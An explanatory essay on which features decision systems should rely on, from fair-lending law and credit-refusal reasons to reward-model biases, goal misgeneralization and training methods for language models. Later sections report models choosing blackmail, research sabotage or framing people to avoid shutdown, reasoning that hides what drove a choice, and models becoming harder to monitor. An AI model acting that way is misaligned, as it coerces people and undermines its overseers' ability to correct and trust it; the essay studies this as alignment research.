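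Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims. On 29 October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the credit rule. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announced the case for the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which represents the plaintiffs. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes it as the second suit against the rule. The Supreme Court's decision on housing still stands, so people refused a mortgage may have a claim under housing law.

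The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on the rule, most of them opposed, and adopted it as proposed, replying that "policy cannot override the law". But the agency had to publish its reasons and answer objections, and opponents can ask a court to reverse the decision. People who object to the choice of pictures in a benchmark have no comparable recourse.

### Reasons owed to the person refused

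The law can also let a lender use a feature but require the lender to disclose it to applicants. American lenders that refuse credit have to disclose the specific principal reasons. Under the CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, these must be factors the lender actually considered or scored. A lender has to disclose "age of automobile" if that was a principal reason, even if the applicant can't see how a car's age relates to repaying a loan. The lender does not have to explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant, so the notice can give "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

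The requirement therefore covers what produced the decision but not what might justify it. The lender may still choose the method for selecting reasons. One approved method compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who barely passed, and another compares them with the average among all applicants. In this invented example, the two methods select different reasons.

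| Factor | Applicant's points | Average among those who barely passed | Average among all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Age of car | 5 | 17 | 18 |

The applicant falls furthest short on the age of the car (by 12 points) when compared with people who barely passed, but on income (by 25 points) when compared with all applicants. A lender that reported only the largest shortfall could truthfully give either reason, depending on which group it used for comparison.

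A lender that uses a complex model may not know which factors mattered. The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) stated that this did not excuse lenders from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that lenders who used approximate explanation methods had to be able to check that the methods were accurate. According to NCLC's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the agency withdrew that guidance in May 2025. The regulation still requires specific and accurate reasons, and the 2026 rule did not amend that requirement.

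European law requires more explanation. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit score. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) reports that the court ruled the customer was entitled to an explanation that would let them understand and challenge the decision. According to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, the scoring company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, but it doesn't have to give the customer the algorithm. If the company claims the details are a trade secret, a court or public authority weighs the competing interests.

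The consumer credit directive adds a right to human intervention when a credit check involves automated processing, according to the European Parliament's summary. The EU's AI Act classes credit-scoring systems as high-risk and will impose further duties on them, but lawmakers have postponed those duties. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* gives the new date for stand-alone systems as 2 December 2027.

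A right to reasons helps someone whose lender has the wrong income on file, because the notice lets them find the mistake. It helps an applicant from group B who lives in the south of the city much less. Her notice would give "district" as the reason, and she could confirm that this is accurate. To discover that the lender refuses 80% of her group and 20% of the other, she would need the other applicants' records.

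## Stating intended reasons for language models

A lender can list the variables in its model, and a legislature can forbid some of them. A program that plays a game or answers questions has no such list, because it takes in a whole screen or conversation and any property of that input could affect what it does. Its developers face the same problem as the makers of image classifiers, because training rewards results and several rules can produce the same results.

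### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents, programs that choose the character's moves. The agents earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still dodged enemies competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

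Langosco and colleagues call the reward used in training the intended objective, and the reward that the agent's behaviour appears to pursue the behavioural objective. Here the intended objective was to reach the coin, and the behavioural objective was to go right. The reward was specified correctly, since the agent received it only for reaching the coin, wherever the coin was. But the agent could earn the same reward by pursuing either objective in every training level, just as the shape rule and the texture rule sorted the cats and elephants equally well.

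An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The standard agent's small advantage may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Training on more varied levels largely solves the problem. Agents did much better when the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in a level.

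A second experiment is closer to the dispute over shape. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a maze with a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. The training reward doesn't determine whether this is a mistake, because neither object is a yellow line. Langosco and colleagues call it a failure only if the agent is meant to collect lines. Somebody still had to decide what the goal was in the maze, whereas in the coin experiment the developers had written the intended goal into the reward and the agent failed to learn it.

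### What reward models learn from comparisons

A programmer can define the reward for a coin in a line of code, but nobody can do that for a good answer to a question about exercise. Developers of language models therefore show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a second model to predict the choices. This reward model gives each answer a score $s$, and the predicted probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is

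$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_1-s_2)}}.$$

The developers then train the language model to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. If $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the original probability of answer $y$ to question $x$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best possible result is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{s(x,y)/\beta}.$$

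This formula can turn a slight preference in people's choices into a strong preference in the model's answers. Suppose two answers are equally helpful and equally probable at first, but people choose the more flattering one 55% of the time. The reward model learns a difference of 0.2 between their scores. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the flattering answer becomes $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, times as probable as the other, and the model gives it 88% of the time.

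In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured how much reward models depend on five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to strengthen one feature while changing as little else as possible. For each feature, they collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs of answers and compared the majority judgment with the reward models' choices. The reward models disagreed with the majority 39.4% of the time on average, and more than half the time for jargon and vagueness.

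The training data contained only weak versions of these preferences. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one of the two answers used jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time. For lists, the figure was 65.5%. In the rewritten pairs, where little else differed, people tended slightly to reject answers with more of the five features, while the reward models tended to score them higher. The models could not learn from the original comparisons that jargon was irrelevant, because it often came with other qualities that people liked.

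The features a reward model favours depend on its data. Reward models are often reported to give longer answers higher scores, but in tests on mathematical problems, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that standard reward models gave longer answers clearly lower scores.

Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected the reward models with extra training pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature was always the rejected one. Average disagreement with human raters fell to 32.5%, but for flattery it rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The original reward models had chosen the flattering answer less often than the raters did, so training them against flattery increased the disagreement. This made the models worse if the raters' preferences define a good answer, but better if flattery is a bad reason to prefer one. The judgment that flattery is a bad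 reason comes from the researchers, not from the people whose choices the models were supposed to predict.

### When one correction creates another problem

Penalising a feature can also make a model rely on a different one. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with the reward

$$\tilde R = R - \lambda\,\frac{n}{100},$$

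where $R$ is the reward model's score and $n$ is the length of the answer in tokens (words or pieces of words). They used three values of $\lambda$, with four training runs for each. As $\lambda$ rose from 0 to 8, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the confidence that the model expressed in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change.

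Training without the length penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. A likely explanation is that dropping qualifications such as "I'm not certain, but" shortens answers, and reward models tend to give confident answers higher scores.

The usual checks would miss this. Developers often test a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers, but the language model will go on to write different ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed collection can always distinguish a correction that removed a bias from one that moved it elsewhere, even if developers know the true quality of every answer. To tell the two apart, developers have to train a model on the corrected reward, or at least use the reward to select among a model's answers, and then measure other features. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections,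 and none came with all the evidence needed.

Another approach is to change the training comparisons. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) discusses methods that train reward models on ties, which are pairs of answers where neither should win, so that the reward models don't reward differences such as length. Someone still has to decide that the two answers are equally good.

### Removing features by hand

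These corrections all start with a feature that someone already suspects. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) instead let a person inspect what a trained classifier uses and remove whatever seems irrelevant. Their example was a classifier that uses a small language model, Pythia-70M, to read a short biography and decide whether its subject is a professor or a nurse. They trained it only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly.

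The individual units inside such a model are rarely interpretable. The researchers therefore used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite the model's internal activity $\mathbf{x}$ as

$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i \mathbf{v}_i + \boldsymbol{\epsilon},$$

where each $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a direction in the space of possible activity, $f_i$ is how strongly that direction is present, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is what the sum fails to capture. For any given text, most of the $f_i$ are zero. The directions that remain often correspond to something a person can recognise, such as words associated with women.

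To find the directions that matter to the classifier, the researchers estimated how much its loss $m$ would change if they set one of them to zero:

$$m(x \mid do(f_i = 0)) - m(x).$$

This left 67 features. The researchers looked at the texts in which each feature was most active and the words it made more probable. They judged 55 features irrelevant to profession and set them to zero. The table gives the results on a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses. Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% means that it no longer follows gender.

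| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then more training on the same biographies | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The edited classifier did about as well as one trained on all four groups, even though its training data included no biographies of male nurses or female professors. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) later used autoencoders specialised in rarer concepts to raise the figure from 76.0% to 88.5% without the additional training.

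Marks and colleagues argue that "the problem with unintended signals is that they are *unintended*", not that they predict poorly. The method follows this principle, so, like the masks used on images, it could equally be used for the opposite aim, in this case to build a classifier for gender. But masks require people to mark each image separately, whereas with this method they judge each feature once, after seeing what it responds to.

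The main doubt is whether the method scales. Sixty-seven features are few enough to read through, and "professor" and "nurse" are easy to separate from gender. A general assistant may use far more features, and many of them will be relevant only to some questions. The autoencoders also left 1% to 15% of the variation in the model's activity unexplained, and people can't inspect features that the autoencoders didn't find.

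### Choosing what a model may learn

Developers can also make this choice before or during training. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders to find the concepts that most clearly distinguish the preferred answers in a dataset from the rejected ones. A user then reviews these concepts and decides which ones the model should not learn. The researchers found that training on Dolci, a widely used open dataset, made a model easier to trick into giving harmful help, which its makers presumably did not want.

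Developers can keep a model from learning a concept in several ways. Casademunt and colleagues proposed one in 2025, which Bhalla and colleagues describe as ablating the concept's representation, so that it is missing from the model's internal activity during fine-tuning. Bhalla and colleagues' version of steering instead adds the unwanted concept to the model's activity during training and removes the addition afterwards. For example, if the preferred answers are overconfident and steering has already made the model overconfident, training puts little pressure on it to become more so. A prompt that asks for overconfident answers during training, and that users never see, works on the same principle.

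The researchers tested these methods by planting traits such as overconfidence and formality in the training data for 5% of prompts. Steering, prompting and changing the reward all substantially reduced the planted traits, though by different amounts. Deleting individual words from the training data was less reliable for traits that run through a whole answer. Changing the reward means subtracting a score for the concept, as the length penalty does for length, so it could also push a model towards another feature that nobody measured.

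### Writing down reasons as well as rules

People can also tell a language model in prose what it should do and why. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, has done this in a document it calls Claude's constitution. A rule might forbid threatening to expose an engineer's affair. The reason behind it, that an AI should not coerce or deceive people to avoid being replaced, also rules out falsifying a rival system's test results, which the rule does not mention.

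In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether teaching a model such reasons changes what it does. They put the model in fictional situations where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time on average. The researchers trained copies of it on several sets of examples.

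| Training examples | Amount of text | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in similar situations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of situations, with ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The researchers got the answers with ethical reasoning by giving the model extra instructions, such as to oppose deception and leave final decisions to people, then deleted those instructions before training. For the advice in the last row, Claude wrote a dilemma and an answer, then rewrote the answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution more closely. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%. People wrote the constitution, but a model decided what it implied in each case.

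Training on the advice examples produced the most impressive result, because those examples least resemble the tests. In the examples, the AI advises a user who faces a dilemma, while in the tests the AI has to act. The model trained on advice also did better than the others on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on situations like those in the tests, almost never used blackmail, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

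In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. The stories included the characters' reasons for their actions. With a large collection of both, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although neither was written to resemble the tests.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than examples of good behaviour alone. The results fit that conclusion, but the comparison between 15% and 3% doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons. The extra instructions also specified which values the model should hold, and they may have made its answers more careful in other ways. A stricter test would add equally long explanations that give no ethical reason, much as researchers used random words to check whether human rationales helped.

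In December, seven months later, Lindsey (2026) gave a less encouraging assessment for Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues show that some methods carry over to new situations better than others, but even the best may not carry over far enough.

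One of their results shows how narrow the effect can be. In a test of research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably better when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name. The name is not a reason for or against sabotage, so its influence is like that of a hospital's marker on an X-ray.

### Whether the stated reason is the one that counts

A model that has learned from explanations will write explanations of its own. In Kutasov and colleagues' tests, models that chose blackmail often wrote that they had to avoid being shut down to serve their goal. After training on advice, a model wrote that using private information to coerce someone would violate basic ethical principles, and it accepted the shutdown. In both cases, the explanation may not be what caused the choice.

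The training results do not establish this. They show that explanations in the training data affect later behaviour, but a particular explanation could still not have influenced the choice it accompanies. "Reasoning" in these experiments means the explanation addressed to the user, and the researchers had turned off the model's longer private reasoning when they made the training examples. As with heat maps, training can improve the explanations without changing what the model relies on, though the better behaviour on separate tests suggests that something besides the wording changed.

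A language model produces text one token at a time, and everything it has written so far becomes part of its input. The reasons it writes can therefore influence its answer only if they come before it, and even then they may be only part of what determines the answer.

That part may be shrinking. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This evidence is mostly about what models leave out. A model may write nothing false and still omit what decided the answer, and someone who reads only the text cannot notice the omission. Lindsey's team is therefore working on methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

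Models can also give misleading reports about how good their answers are. In Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, the model trained to be brief expressed more confidence while getting fewer answers right, and its confidence became a worse guide to which answers were correct. After training on the constitution, Kutasov and colleagues' models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what "you" think. A model's description of the character it is supposed to have may not accurately describe the model.

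The most direct check is to change one factor at a time, as Pfungst did with Clever Hans. Suppose a model rejects a job application and gives lack of experience as the reason. A tester can add five years of experience and see whether the decision changes, then restore the original and change only the applicant's name. If the first change makes no difference and the second does, the decision depended on the name rather than the stated reason. This works well for a single decision with a few identifiable facts, but it is harder to apply to a long conversation in which the model gives a dozen reasons, several of which might each have been enough.

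### Where the comparison with shape and texture breaks down

The coin and biographies examples fit the comparison well, and the maze with the yellow gem is nearly the same experiment as the cat with elephant skin.

Researchers have not agreed on a list of cues for written answers. Those who study object recognition mostly argue about shape, texture and colour, and they can try to change one at a time. For written answers, Bharadwaj and colleagues chose five features, and Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least three: length, confidence and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user). Each list leaves out features that might matter, such as humour or the order of the arguments. Even a test of many features can only show, in Lamparth and colleagues' words, "no substitution within the measured panel". Autoencoders produce a much longer list, but people still have to work out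 what each entry means.

The same feature can also be a good reason in one answer and a bad one in another. A long answer suits a request for a full history of the French Revolution, but not a request for its date. Developers of language models can write such a condition in a sentence, such as "ignore this unless the user asks about it", which gives them an advantage over developers who mark features with a mask on a photograph.

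People also agree much less about answers than about pictures. Adults almost always chose shape over texture in the composite pictures, while people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study preferred the flattering answer about half the time. That average doesn't show whether the raters disagreed with one another or whether flattery suited some answers better than others. But two raters could understand the same compliment in the same way and still disagree about whether it improved the answer.

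That kind of disagreement is about values, and reading the text more closely won't resolve it. Suppose a user asks whether to report a friend who is claiming unemployment benefit while working for cash. One person thinks the model should put loyalty first, and another thinks it should put the law first. Both understand the question and know the facts. The way English speakers use "friend" or "fraud" can't settle the question, though their usage can settle what "dax" refers to. A developer could tell the model to present both sides and leave the decision to the user, but someone who thinks the fraud is plainly wrong would object to that too.
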